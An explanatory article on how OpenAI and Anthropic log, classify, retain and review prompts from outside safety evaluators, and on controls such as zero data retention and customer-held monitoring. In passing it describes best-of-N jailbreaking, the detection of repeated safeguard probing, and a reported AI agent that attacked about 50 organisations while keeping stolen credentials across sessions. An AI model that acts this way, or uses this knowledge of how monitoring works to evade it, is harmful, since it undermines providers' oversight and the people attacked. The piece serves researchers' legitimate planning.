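# Retention, logging and confidentiality of safety experiments run through commercial AI APIs

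## What a provider receives when a safety experiment runs through its API

Most of the strongest AI models are closed. The company that trains such a model keeps it on its own computers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Academics, government institutes, non-profits and hired auditors use the same APIs as other customers to test models for safety. These outside evaluators might check whether a model will help with a cyberattack, or whether it lies when lying would earn it a better score. Running these tests means sending them to the provider, the company that runs the model. The provider usually also built the model and has an interest in the results.

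Whether a provider can see unpublished tests, and could act on them before the results are published, depends partly on the technical setup and partly on the contract. Neither is evidence of what any provider has done with a test.

### The path of one request

Suppose a university team has written 300 scenarios to test whether a model will admit a mistake it made earlier in a long task. A script on the team's computer takes one scenario, adds settings and an API key (a secret string that identifies the paying account), and sends all of this to the provider.

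OpenAI (2026) encrypts traffic between itself and its customers with TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing, and encrypts the data it stores. TLS prevents anyone between the customer and the provider from reading a message, but the provider's end has to decrypt the message to use it. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt messages inside the chosen region. Encrypting stored data protects it if someone steals a disk, but a provider that holds the keys can still read it.

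Once the text is decrypted, the provider's systems check the API key, meter the usage for billing, and pass the text to the model and to one or more classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible hacking". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says that a filter evaluates prompts and outputs in real time and that other algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse. When those algorithms find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models review the sample by default, and human reviewers also do so where necessary.

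The model needs readable text, so every request exists as plain text on machines the provider controls, except in special set-ups such as secure enclaves, whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. This is true whatever the contract promises about what happens to the text afterwards. The reply is then encrypted and sent back to the team.

A team running a safety experiment can keep the answer key, the grading code and its notes on expected results on its own computer, so that the provider receives only the questions and the model's answers. But evaluators often use a second model to grade the first model's answers, and if both come from the same provider, it also receives the grading instructions. In an agent test, the model may also send data to outside tools, and that data falls under the retention policy of whoever runs each tool.

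The route also determines which company receives the prompts. Microsoft states that prompts sent to OpenAI's models through Azure are not available to OpenAI. An evaluator who uses Azure has to trust Microsoft, which earns money from the models but did not build them.

### What stays behind

A provider may keep several kinds of record after the exchange. One is the abuse-monitoring log, which the provider uses to detect misuse. OpenAI's log may contain prompts, responses and material derived from them, such as classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps it for up to thirty days by default.

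Application state is data that the provider stores because a feature needs it, such as an uploaded file, a saved conversation or a batch job. Evaluators often create application state because batch processing is convenient for running thousands of prompts, and a provider has to store a job to queue it. OpenAI also offers a hosted evaluation feature and keeps the data it stores for that feature until the customer deletes it.

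Many evaluators hope to avoid both kinds of record through zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after returning the response. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic offers ZDR but excludes batch jobs and uploaded files from it. Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using these features, so if a script switches to batch mode to save money, the whole set of questions will be stored and the team will see no error message.

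Classifier scores are a separate record from the text they describe, and a provider may keep them longer. Classifiers flag prompts and outputs that may breach the provider's usage policy. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

The provider also receives account and billing metadata, which OpenAI calls system data. This includes account details, usage statistics, support requests and the "structured output schema", a template that forces the model's reply into named fields. If the university team asks for fields called "admits_error" and "blames_user", it has more or less written its hypothesis into the template, which OpenAI does not class as customer content. Anthropic caches schemas too, for up to a day after their last use, even under ZDR.

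Even without the text of any prompts or responses, a provider that saw a known safety institute's account send a burst of ten thousand requests to a model released that week would have reason to suspect an evaluation was under way, though it would not know what was being tested. Using someone else's account would hide the institute's name but could break the provider's terms. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys.

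A legal hold is a duty to keep data that may be evidence in a lawsuit. It can require a provider to keep existing records of an experiment that it would otherwise delete, even if the evaluator is not a party to the case.

### Four questions inside the word "confidential"

For an evaluator, a test's confidentiality involves at least four questions: whether the provider stores the text, whether its staff can read it, whether its software analyses it, and whether the company can train models on it.

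Suppose the university team gets ZDR, and one of its scenarios involves an assistant that has leaked a password. The provider will not train on the scenario and does not plan to store it, but a classifier still processes it in transit and may well label it as hacking. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that where the company grants ZDR for its most capable models, its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still run on all traffic. The label can lead to storage, because Anthropic reserves the right to retain flagged text even when the customer has ZDR. OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. It covers images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company must report by law.

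A provider can also store text but restrict who reads it. OpenAI can require particular customers to use a mode called private retention for particular models. In this mode, it stores the text in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review. Anthropic stores text sent to its Covered Models, the Claude models it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, and lets a small group of reviewers see it only under certain conditions.

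| Arrangement | Does the provider store the text? | Can staff read it? | Does software analyse it? | Does the provider train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Yes | Yes, for support, abuse investigations and legal compliance | Yes | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | No, apart from excepted features and images | No, apart from excepted images | Yes | Only if the customer opts in |
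| OpenAI API, private retention | Yes, encrypted | Only if the law requires it | Yes | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic Covered Model, default | Yes | Only through a controlled path, for example after a flag | Yes | Only with the customer's permission |

The entries in the training column barely vary, so an evaluator can infer little about the other columns from "we do not train on your data." The entries in the software column do not vary at all. Azure fits this pattern, since automated review may continue even when Microsoft switches off storage and human review for an approved customer.

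A provider's terms can also let it analyse data for purposes other than detecting misuse. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, preserved one such clause from OpenAI's enterprise privacy page in *Automated Content Classification of Business Data*. OpenAI may run any business data through classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used", and it treats the resulting labels as metadata. On a plain reading, that would let OpenAI count how much of its traffic looks like model testing, though the clause is not evidence that it does so.

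Limits on staff access can rest on policy or on technical design, and most evaluators today rely on policy. OpenAI limits access to text in its ordinary logs to authorised employees and specialised contractors, according to a July 2026 copy held by ConductAtlas. This rule restricts people who could otherwise read the text, whereas a provider that does not hold the decryption key cannot decrypt it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, says that technical designs can give stronger and more checkable guarantees than policy alone, though appeals, incidents and software updates remain hard to handle.

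### Why safety experiments are unusual traffic

Providers wrote these rules with ordinary business customers in mind, and a safety experiment differs from ordinary business in ways that matter here.

The text a provider receives from a safety experiment often contains harmful requests. A team that measures whether a model will explain how to break into a power station has to ask it how to do so. This can even look like a breach of contract, because a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. A classifier that processes only the text has little information to distinguish a tester from an attacker. A flag can lengthen storage and lead to human review, so the prompts that an evaluator most wants to protect may be the ones a provider is most likely to keep and read. Some safety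 experiments, such as scenarios about flattery or admitting errors, contain little that a misuse classifier would flag.

The value of the experiment may also depend on secrecy. Some evaluators maintain a private test set, whose questions they withhold from the public so that nobody can train a model on them. If the questions or answers get into a model's training data anyway (researchers call this contamination), the model can score well by recall, and the set no longer measures what its makers intended. Other evaluators need secrecy only until they publish. If the provider learns of a failure early and patches that one behaviour, readers will not be able to reproduce the result, even though the broader weakness may remain. A quick fix can be good for users, and many researchers deliberately report dangerous flaws to the provider, but they would still prefer to choose when to do so.

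The provider also has a commercial interest in the result. A test of OpenAI's model is about OpenAI's product, whereas a bank's loan files are of no particular use to OpenAI. A bad test result can drive away customers or attract a regulator's attention.

The standard contracts do not specifically address this conflict. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) requires everyone it authorises to handle customer data to keep it confidential, but it defines customer data as personal data, and an invented scenario about a fictional engineer contains none. The company's general business terms help more because they treat customers' inputs and outputs as confidential information, though OpenAI may still use it to perform the contract. Abuse monitoring fairly clearly falls within that exception, but it is harder to say whether studying an evaluator's prompts to improve a safety filter would.

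### Secrecy against detection

Providers have a serious reason, unrelated to evaluators, for wanting to keep text. Some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation looks like a failed attempt, and the attack is visible only when they are viewed together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen credentials, where the warning sign is a change in an account's usual behavior. Anthropic concludes that scanning each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough.

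The argument seems right, but evaluators do the same things as attackers. Researchers use best-of-N jailbreaking to measure how robust a model is. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists, among the patterns the company wants to catch, people who repeatedly probe safeguards and people who disguise threats as routine research. From the provider's side, a real evaluator fits the first description and could be mistaken for the second. The stored window that exposes an attack exposes an experiment just as well. One scenario about a leaked password reveals very little, but all 300, with their variations and control conditions, come close to revealing the study's design.

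OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards a similar compromise, in which the customer can hold the stored text and the provider's software searches it for patterns. The two companies had looked far apart in August, when Axios published *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

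For an evaluator, this would be an improvement on a log that the provider holds, but it suits a bank better. Anthropic developed its version with more than a hundred customers in industries such as finance, healthcare and law. Letting customers review their own flags makes sense when the threat is a rogue employee or a stolen key, but less when the customer might be the attacker, and a provider would have trouble ruling that out for a small, little-known lab that sends jailbreaks all day. A customer contesting an enforcement decision by OpenAI can choose to share the relevant content with the company. An evaluator whose account OpenAI has suspended halfway through a study may therefore have to decide whether to show OpenAI the test in order to finish it.

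## OpenAI's thirty-day log and the controls that limit it

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log covers every feature of its API by default and keeps content for 30 days, a long time for a small study. If the university team runs its 300 scenarios on a Monday and posts its paper six weeks later, OpenAI will have held the prompts and answers for most of that time, and authorised staff could have read them for the purposes its terms allow.

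OpenAI keeps logs for longer than thirty days if the law requires it, as a court order did in 2025, or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". OpenAI itself judges when this second exception applies, and the exception has no end date. A working jailbreak is arguably a danger to OpenAI's services, so the exception could cover the log of a successful safety test. The wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI would apply it to a recognised research group.

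### Two controls that OpenAI has to approve

A customer can apply for one of two controls, Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) or zero data retention (ZDR). MAM keeps customer content out of the log on every endpoint, apart from rare cases involving images and files, but doesn't affect application state. (An endpoint is an address within the API that handles one kind of request, such as uploading a file.) ZDR does the same for the log and also stops some endpoints from saving application state. A setting called `store` controls whether OpenAI saves an exchange for later. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats `store` as false on its two main text endpoints, even if the customer's script sets it to true.

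Evaluators can't turn on these controls themselves. They have to contact the sales team, get OpenAI's approval and accept additional requirements. They also become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. This is awkward for someone testing OpenAI's product, because they have to tell the company that they want to keep something out of its logs before they can do so. The application doesn't have to reveal any test questions, but it does link a name, and probably a purpose, to the account.

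Approval doesn't guarantee that the control is on for a given experiment. An approved organisation picks a default, and each project can inherit that default, choose the other control or select "None". If a research group has ZDR as its default but one old project is set to "None", prompts sent with a key from that project go into an ordinary 30-day log.

Both controls exclude "customer content" from the log, but the exclusion does not mention the classifier outputs that the log can also contain. Read literally, it would allow OpenAI to leave a prompt about stealing passwords out of the log but keep a label marking it as possible hacking. One label reveals little, but several thousand timestamped labels from one account would give a fair idea of what the account was doing.

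Evaluators outside the United States have another reason to apply. OpenAI will store data in a region such as Europe, Japan or the United Kingdom only for customers who are approved for these controls and have signed a retention amendment. OpenAI runs its models within the region for Europe but not for the United Kingdom or Japan, so it may process a British team's prompts abroad and store them there temporarily. Regional addresses also cost 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Regional storage may satisfy a university's lawyers, but it does not affect which OpenAI employees can read the text.

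### One experiment, three settings

Suppose the university team extends its study to test whether a model becomes less honest in general after training on examples of an assistant that blames others for its mistakes. This requires fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a customer's own examples.

On day 1 the team sends 5,000 prompts to the original model as a batch, to get a baseline. It uploads a file of training examples and runs a fine-tuning job on it. It then tests the new model through the evals endpoint, which is OpenAI's hosted evaluation feature, and through the responses and chat-completions endpoints, which both return a model's answer to a prompt.

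The table follows from OpenAI's published rules for each endpoint. It applies if the team sends only text, deletes nothing and leaves the `store` setting at its default, and if no legal hold applies and OpenAI does not invoke any of its exceptions.

| What OpenAI may hold | Default | MAM | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs in the abuse-monitoring log | Day 1; gone by day 31 | Nothing | Nothing |
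| The batch of 5,000 prompts | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 |
| The fine-tuning file | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 |
| The fine-tuning job | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 |
| Data in the evals feature | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 | Days 1, 31 and 90 |
| Saved exchanges from the responses endpoint | Day 1; possibly days 31 and 90 | Day 1; possibly days 31 and 90 | Nothing |
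| Saved exchanges from chat completions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Encrypted prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |

ZDR changes only two of the eight rows, the abuse-monitoring log and the saved exchanges from the responses endpoint. Files, batches, fine-tuning jobs and evals are not eligible for ZDR, and OpenAI can keep their application state until the customer deletes it, whichever control the customer has. Most of the study therefore remains stored: the baseline questions, the training examples and the tests run through the evals feature. A team could truthfully tell its ethics board that it has zero data retention while most of the experiment is still stored in its OpenAI account three months later.

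MAM and ZDR differ only in the row for the responses endpoint. By default, OpenAI saves these exchanges for at least 30 days, and the published rule doesn't guarantee their deletion by any particular date. A team with MAM can avoid this by setting `store` to false in every request. With ZDR, the exchanges aren't saved even if someone forgets to do so.

A script can run a long job in "background mode" and check on it later. OpenAI writes the response to disk for about ten minutes so that the script can collect it. Under MAM, OpenAI then deletes the response by default, whereas it saves ordinary responses by default. The script can override either default with the `store` setting.

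The cache in the last row is probably the team's smallest concern. When many prompts begin with the same text, OpenAI can save the model's intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them. Evaluations often produce such prompts because each scenario tends to follow the same long set of instructions. OpenAI stores the calculations encrypted, for at most 24 hours, on the machines that run the model. Developers can set a minimum cache lifetime for recent models, but this doesn't change the 24-hour maximum.

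### Getting the data out again

The team can store its data for much less time than the table suggests by deleting files by hand or giving each one an expiry date when uploading it. Under the default setting, though, OpenAI also keeps an abuse-monitoring log for file uploads, batches, fine-tuning and evals, and the team can't delete that log. If the team deletes its training file on day 2, the log may still contain the examples until day 30.

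MAM keeps content out of the log, so if the team also sets `store` to false and promptly deletes its application state, it gets close to what it would have had under ZDR. It does have to trust that deletion works as described, and deletion is sometimes slow. For the older Assistants feature, OpenAI removes objects from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them, and it keeps undeleted objects indefinitely.

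The choice of endpoint also affects how much OpenAI retains. The team could send its 5,000 baseline prompts one at a time through chat completions and grade the answers on its own computer instead of using the evals feature. Under ZDR, OpenAI would then keep no text from the baseline beyond the day-long cache. The team would lose the convenience of a batch and need a script to handle errors and rate limits, which would take perhaps an afternoon to write.

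Fine-tuning has no such route, because the file has to be on OpenAI's servers before the job can start, and none of the three settings changes that. Researchers studying whether fine-tuning removes a closed model's safety training therefore have to upload their training data and rely on deleting it afterwards.

The 30-day limit does not apply to OpenAI's conversations endpoint, which remembers earlier messages and is therefore convenient for tests that run over many turns, such as checking whether a model will admit a mistake it made twenty messages ago. OpenAI lists the retention period for this endpoint as "until deleted" for both the abuse-monitoring log and application state, and the endpoint is not eligible for ZDR. A more private design keeps the conversation in the team's own script and sends the full history with each new message.

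OpenAI keeps no prompts from its moderation endpoint, a classifier that customers can call to check text for harmful content. A team could run its prompts through the endpoint beforehand to see which ones are likely to be flagged. The results would be only a rough guide, since the classifiers that monitor live traffic may work differently. OpenAI would also still have to process the text.

### How Private Safety Processing works

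Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's safety systems assess each interaction separately and then lose sight of it. Private Safety Processing (PSP) lets them compare interactions over time while keeping the text away from OpenAI's staff. The sequence, as OpenAI described it in August 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. A request arrives, and the existing automated checks assess it on its own.
2. The prompt and response go into storage. In a ZDR deployment this is storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which the text sits on OpenAI's infrastructure but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy.
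3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
4. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action against the customer.
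6. The customer can investigate the alert using its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain itself, it can choose to share relevant material with OpenAI.

The third step requires the most trust. Software that looks for patterns in text generally has to process it in readable form, so customer-held keys cannot keep the text entirely hidden from OpenAI's systems. Enterprise Key Management, an older, separate OpenAI product, shows how such keys usually work. One key encrypts the data, and a master key that never leaves the customer's cloud account encrypts the first key. To open the data, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to decrypt the first key, then uses that key to decrypt the data. The customer can cut off access by refusing these requests, but as long as it grants them, OpenAI's systems can work with the plain text.

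PSP may arrange its keys differently, but it faces the same basic problem. The promise that no employee can read the text depends on confining the decrypted text to software that employees cannot look inside. Tetali's talk names two technologies that can help. Confidential computing isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what software it is running. OpenAI writes the program that produces the alert, so customers still need some way to notice if an update makes the alert more detailed.

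Even if all of this works as described, an alert still gives OpenAI some information about an evaluator's work. If OpenAI receives "cyber misuse, high severity" for a well-known safety institute's account in the week of a model's release, it can guess that the institute is testing the new model's hacking abilities. OpenAI does not learn the questions, so it could not train a model on them or patch the specific failures they expose, but it could examine the model's hacking abilities closely before the institute publishes. This leak hardly matters to an evaluator protecting a private test set, but it matters more to one who wants the finding to surprise the company.

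False alarms are a related worry. When OpenAI previewed the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details on how it would handle them. More accurate detection would help a bank whose fraud team writes alarming prompts. It would do little for a jailbreak researcher, because the software has correctly detected an attempt to break the safeguards, and the researcher's reason for it has to come from outside the text.

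The appeal process could supply it. An evaluator might start with proof of affiliation, a general description of the study, and perhaps a few sample prompts that it doesn't need to keep confidential. OpenAI has not promised to accept this in place of the full record. Making an arrangement with a named contact at the company before the study begins seems better than appealing during it, although OpenAI would then know that a test is coming.

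PSP also shifts some work onto the evaluator, who must set up their own storage and meet further technical and operational requirements to use it with ZDR. This is harder for a four-person lab than for a bank, which already has a department for such work. The lab has to build a secure store, connect it to OpenAI's systems and keep it running, and a mistake may expose its own test set. The limits on endpoints also still apply, so batches and fine-tuning files persist under PSP as they do under ordinary ZDR.

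### How far the rollout has gone

In August, OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began that month, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP among its data controls, provided a set-up guide, and referred customers to an appendix of the white paper for details of a related mode.

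PSP is one half of a package for businesses called Private Intelligence. The other half, Private Inference, applies while the model is processing the text. On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report citing OpenAI's product page, noted that Private Inference combines confidential computing with controls that outsiders can verify, and that OpenAI had not yet set a price. According to the Bloomberg reporter Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the aim is to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its technology processes them.

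Evaluators would gain more from Private Inference than from PSP. PSP limits what OpenAI stores and what its staff can see, but the model still receives the prompt as plain text on machines OpenAI controls. Private Inference is meant to change that. It is still in early (alpha) testing, and OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch. The project's leader called the test a first step and said the company was preparing more computing capacity. A team planning an experiment for early 2027 should probably assume it won't have access.

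### When OpenAI can take the controls away

An evaluator approved for ZDR may later lose it for the model it wants to test. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or MAM for particular customers. It must notify those customers in writing beforehand, and can then apply one of two replacement modes.

Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps text in encrypted logs that people may read only if the law requires it. The published terms set no conditions that OpenAI must meet before imposing this mode. They also leave some doubt about who holds the encryption keys. If only the customer held them, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out a legally required review, so the exception may mean that OpenAI can decrypt the text on its own.

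It is also unclear how much text Private Retention captures. OpenAI's general description refers only to customer content, but in a note on one endpoint, OpenAI says that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, and that the same policy covers the responses endpoint. It does not give the sampling rate there. At a rate of one in a hundred, about 50 of the team's 5,000 prompts would go into the log, plus any that a classifier had flagged. Fifty prompts would be enough to show what the test was about, though nobody could rebuild the full set from them.

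OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only on narrower grounds, but the consequences are harsher. It must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may read it. Retention of all other content does not change.

Which mode is worse depends on the experiment. Safety Retention would capture very little of a study of flattery, because almost nothing in it looks dangerous, while Private Retention could still store a sample. In a study of cyberattacks, the prompts are the kind that classifiers flag, so OpenAI's reviewers could read most of the test under Safety Retention. Private Retention would keep the same prompts on OpenAI's infrastructure, but people would not normally see them, so most researchers running such a study would surely prefer it.

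Both modes cover only a few endpoints, mainly responses and chat completions. They exclude batches, files, fine-tuning and evals, so Private Retention does not protect data in those features from human review.

Advance notice helps because it lets an evaluator stop before sending anything more. But OpenAI can choose the models, and it has most reason to choose the newest and most capable ones, which outside evaluators also most want to test. The clause gives OpenAI this power over customers who are evaluators, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever used it on them.

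OpenAI scans image and file inputs as they arrive and keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for human review, whatever controls the customer has negotiated, including MAM and Private Retention. This exception doesn't affect text-only experiments. If a team tests how a model handles medical photographs or family pictures, a false alarm could lead to a reviewer seeing one of its images, and its consent forms should account for that.

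### What "thirty days" means from one record to the next

The 30-day periods in these policies differ in meaning. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days, with exceptions, and keeps saved exchanges on the responses endpoint for at least 30 days. Anthropic requires that text from its Mythos and Fable models be kept for 30 days. Since late November 2026, Metz reported, business customers have been able to keep that text in their own cloud storage instead of Anthropic's.

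| Record | Period, as of November 2026 | What the period means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days | A maximum, with exceptions for law and for protection from harm |
| OpenAI, saved exchanges on the responses endpoint | At least 30 days | A minimum, which the customer can avoid with `store` set to false |
| OpenAI, conversations endpoint | Until the customer deletes the data | No fixed limit |
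| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable models | 30 days | A requirement, which business customers can meet with their own storage |

None of these periods applies to another company's service. A team that sends the same questions to Google's Gemini API, xAI or OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure has to check each company's rules separately, and a short retention period at one provider does not protect questions that another keeps for longer.

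## Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models

For most of its models, Anthropic automatically deletes commercial API prompts and outputs within 30 days, a schedule much like OpenAI's. This applies unless the customer has agreed other terms, uses a feature that stores data for longer, or sends something that Anthropic needs to keep to obey the law or enforce its usage policy. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

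Some smaller exceptions could also affect researchers. If a team reports a strange answer through a feedback button or a bug report, Anthropic keeps the data tied to that report for five years. If the contract allows it, Anthropic may also anonymise a customer's data and keep it longer for research or statistics. Anonymising removes details of real people, so a test based on an invented scenario could remain intact.

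Anthropic's developer documentation gives a different default, under which Anthropic retains no conversation content except for Covered Models. The two statements could both be true, because "within 30 days" is a maximum and immediate deletion would satisfy it. But the same documentation tells customers to ask the sales team for ZDR, which would be pointless if every customer already had it, and Anthropic labels the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". The 30-day wording on the privacy page, though, dates from June 2026 or earlier, so it may be out of date. Until Anthropic reconciles the two, evaluators without a ZDR agreement should assume that Anthropic may hold their prompts for 30 days.

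### The rule of 9 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. From that day Anthropic required every prompt and output for both models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate buyers, those agreements did not apply to traffic through either model, and customers could not opt out.

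The rule applies to every model on Anthropic's list of Covered Models. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Each customer's existing terms continued to apply to Anthropic's other models, including the Opus series.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only when software can compare many requests. A later example comes from its September threat report. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions. Software that checked each request separately would probably have missed much of this.

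Anthropic's argument supports keeping data for some time, but doesn't establish how long. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out, Anthropic argued for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing that detection needs 30 days specifically. A shorter period would barely help evaluators. A team can run 300 scenarios in an afternoon, so any retention period long enough to expose a slow attack would also cover the whole study.

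Anthropic also promised to limit access to the stored text. Only a few approved reviewers can read it, and the company records each time they access it in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. On its list of Covered Models, Anthropic describes the 30 days as a minimum and adds safety investigations as a reason for keeping text longer.

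An ordinary university team would have to take most of this on trust, because the access log belongs to Anthropic and only "eligible" organisations can get audit logs of their own. According to Forrester's summary, Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on the text or use it for anything except safety, but the safety purposes include catching new jailbreaks. If a reviewer found a working jailbreak among the team's prompts, Anthropic could tighten a classifier to block it without breaking that promise, and the team's result might no longer reproduce by the time the paper came out. That the rule allows this is not evidence that Anthropic has ever done it to an evaluator.

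### What customers objected to, and what they got

In a report quoted by Metz, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not do the same. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models.

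Regulated firms told Anthropic that adding another company to those they trust with data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. These firms accepted that someone should investigate alarming traffic, but they wanted to choose that person themselves.

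Evaluators would object even to a trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic, because Anthropic made the model they are testing. The remedy Anthropic built for the banks would help with this objection too, if evaluators could get it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, previewed that remedy in a CNBC interview in late August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The company announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and opened a public beta in late November. Like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, EFS lets the customer hold the stored text. Prompts and outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. The cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software to scan the store for 15 minutes at a time.

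If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect. The case contains no prompts or responses. Metz reported that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's staff and the cloud provider's staff cannot review the conversations, and the data is not used to train models or classifiers. Anthropic would therefore be much less likely to patch a jailbreak in the team's prompts early than under the ordinary rule, although it would still learn from an alert that the software had found a worrying pattern.

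Anthropic announced customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate EFS options, each of which the customer has to turn on. A team that turned on only storage may not have ruled out human review by Anthropic, so it should check all three. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and storing the text of a few hundred scenarios costs almost nothing.

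Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models until EFS is ready. The arrangement covers only "their own internal business applications", and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

The 30-day rule remains the default for every Covered Model, and customers who do not qualify for an exception must still accept it. Headlines that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement were therefore exaggerated.

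### Whether outside researchers can qualify

Researchers can apply for EFS, but Anthropic has published no criteria from which they could predict whether they will get it. Anthropic uses its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, to confirm an organisation's eligibility, and warns that completing it does not guarantee access. It names no separate route for academics, non-profits or government institutes.

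Anthropic comes closest to giving a criterion when it describes EFS as being for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. A hospital research group that tests a model on patient notes has a good claim under that description. A university team might point to conditions set by its ethics board. A small jailbreak lab that uses only invented prompts has no regulator to cite. It wants secrecy because Anthropic makes the product it is testing, and Anthropic doesn't mention that reason.

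Temporary ZDR looks harder to get because of the phrase "internal business applications". A bank testing Fable 5.2 before letting its staff use it fairly clearly fits the phrase, but an outside team testing the model to publish its failures would need a loose reading of it. Anthropic might accept that reading, and the sales team can authorise exceptions, but a researcher should describe the purpose honestly when asking and get the answer in writing. Anthropic would then know that a test was coming, which is also a problem with OpenAI's approval process.

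Anthropic has offered scientists free seats on its Team subscription for up to a year, but the Team product's own interface cannot have ZDR. An outside evaluator without written approval should plan as if the 30-day rule applies.

### The error message and the workspace setting

If the university team has ZDR for its Anthropic account and changes the model name in its script from an Opus model to Claude Fable 5, the API rejects the request with a 400 error and a message that the organisation or workspace "must have data retention enabled". The same requirement covers Fable 5.2. The error prevents a team from coming under the 30-day rule just by editing one line of code. Anthropic gives ZDR customers no such warning about batch jobs, which it stores for 29 days.

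The team can go ahead and keep ZDR for its other work, because an Anthropic account can contain several workspaces, each with its own settings. An administrator opens the data retention page in the developer console, picks a workspace, selects standard 30-day retention and accepts the terms that appear. The Covered Models then work in that workspace, and the others keep ZDR. The Default Workspace always follows the setting for the whole organisation, so the team needs to create another workspace for this.

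The team should send only Fable prompts from the new workspace. Anthropic says that ZDR is not available in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model, so if the team also runs the same 300 scenarios on an Opus model there for comparison, those prompts lose ZDR too. Whether Anthropic would then keep them depends on which of its two statements about the default is right. The team can avoid this uncertainty by running the comparison from the old workspace.

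ZDR also never covers the console, including its playground, a web page for trying out prompts. Researchers often try a few prompts by hand before they write a script, and those are likely to be the ones they think most revealing. A team that wants to keep its prompts out of storage should run even these early tests through the API.

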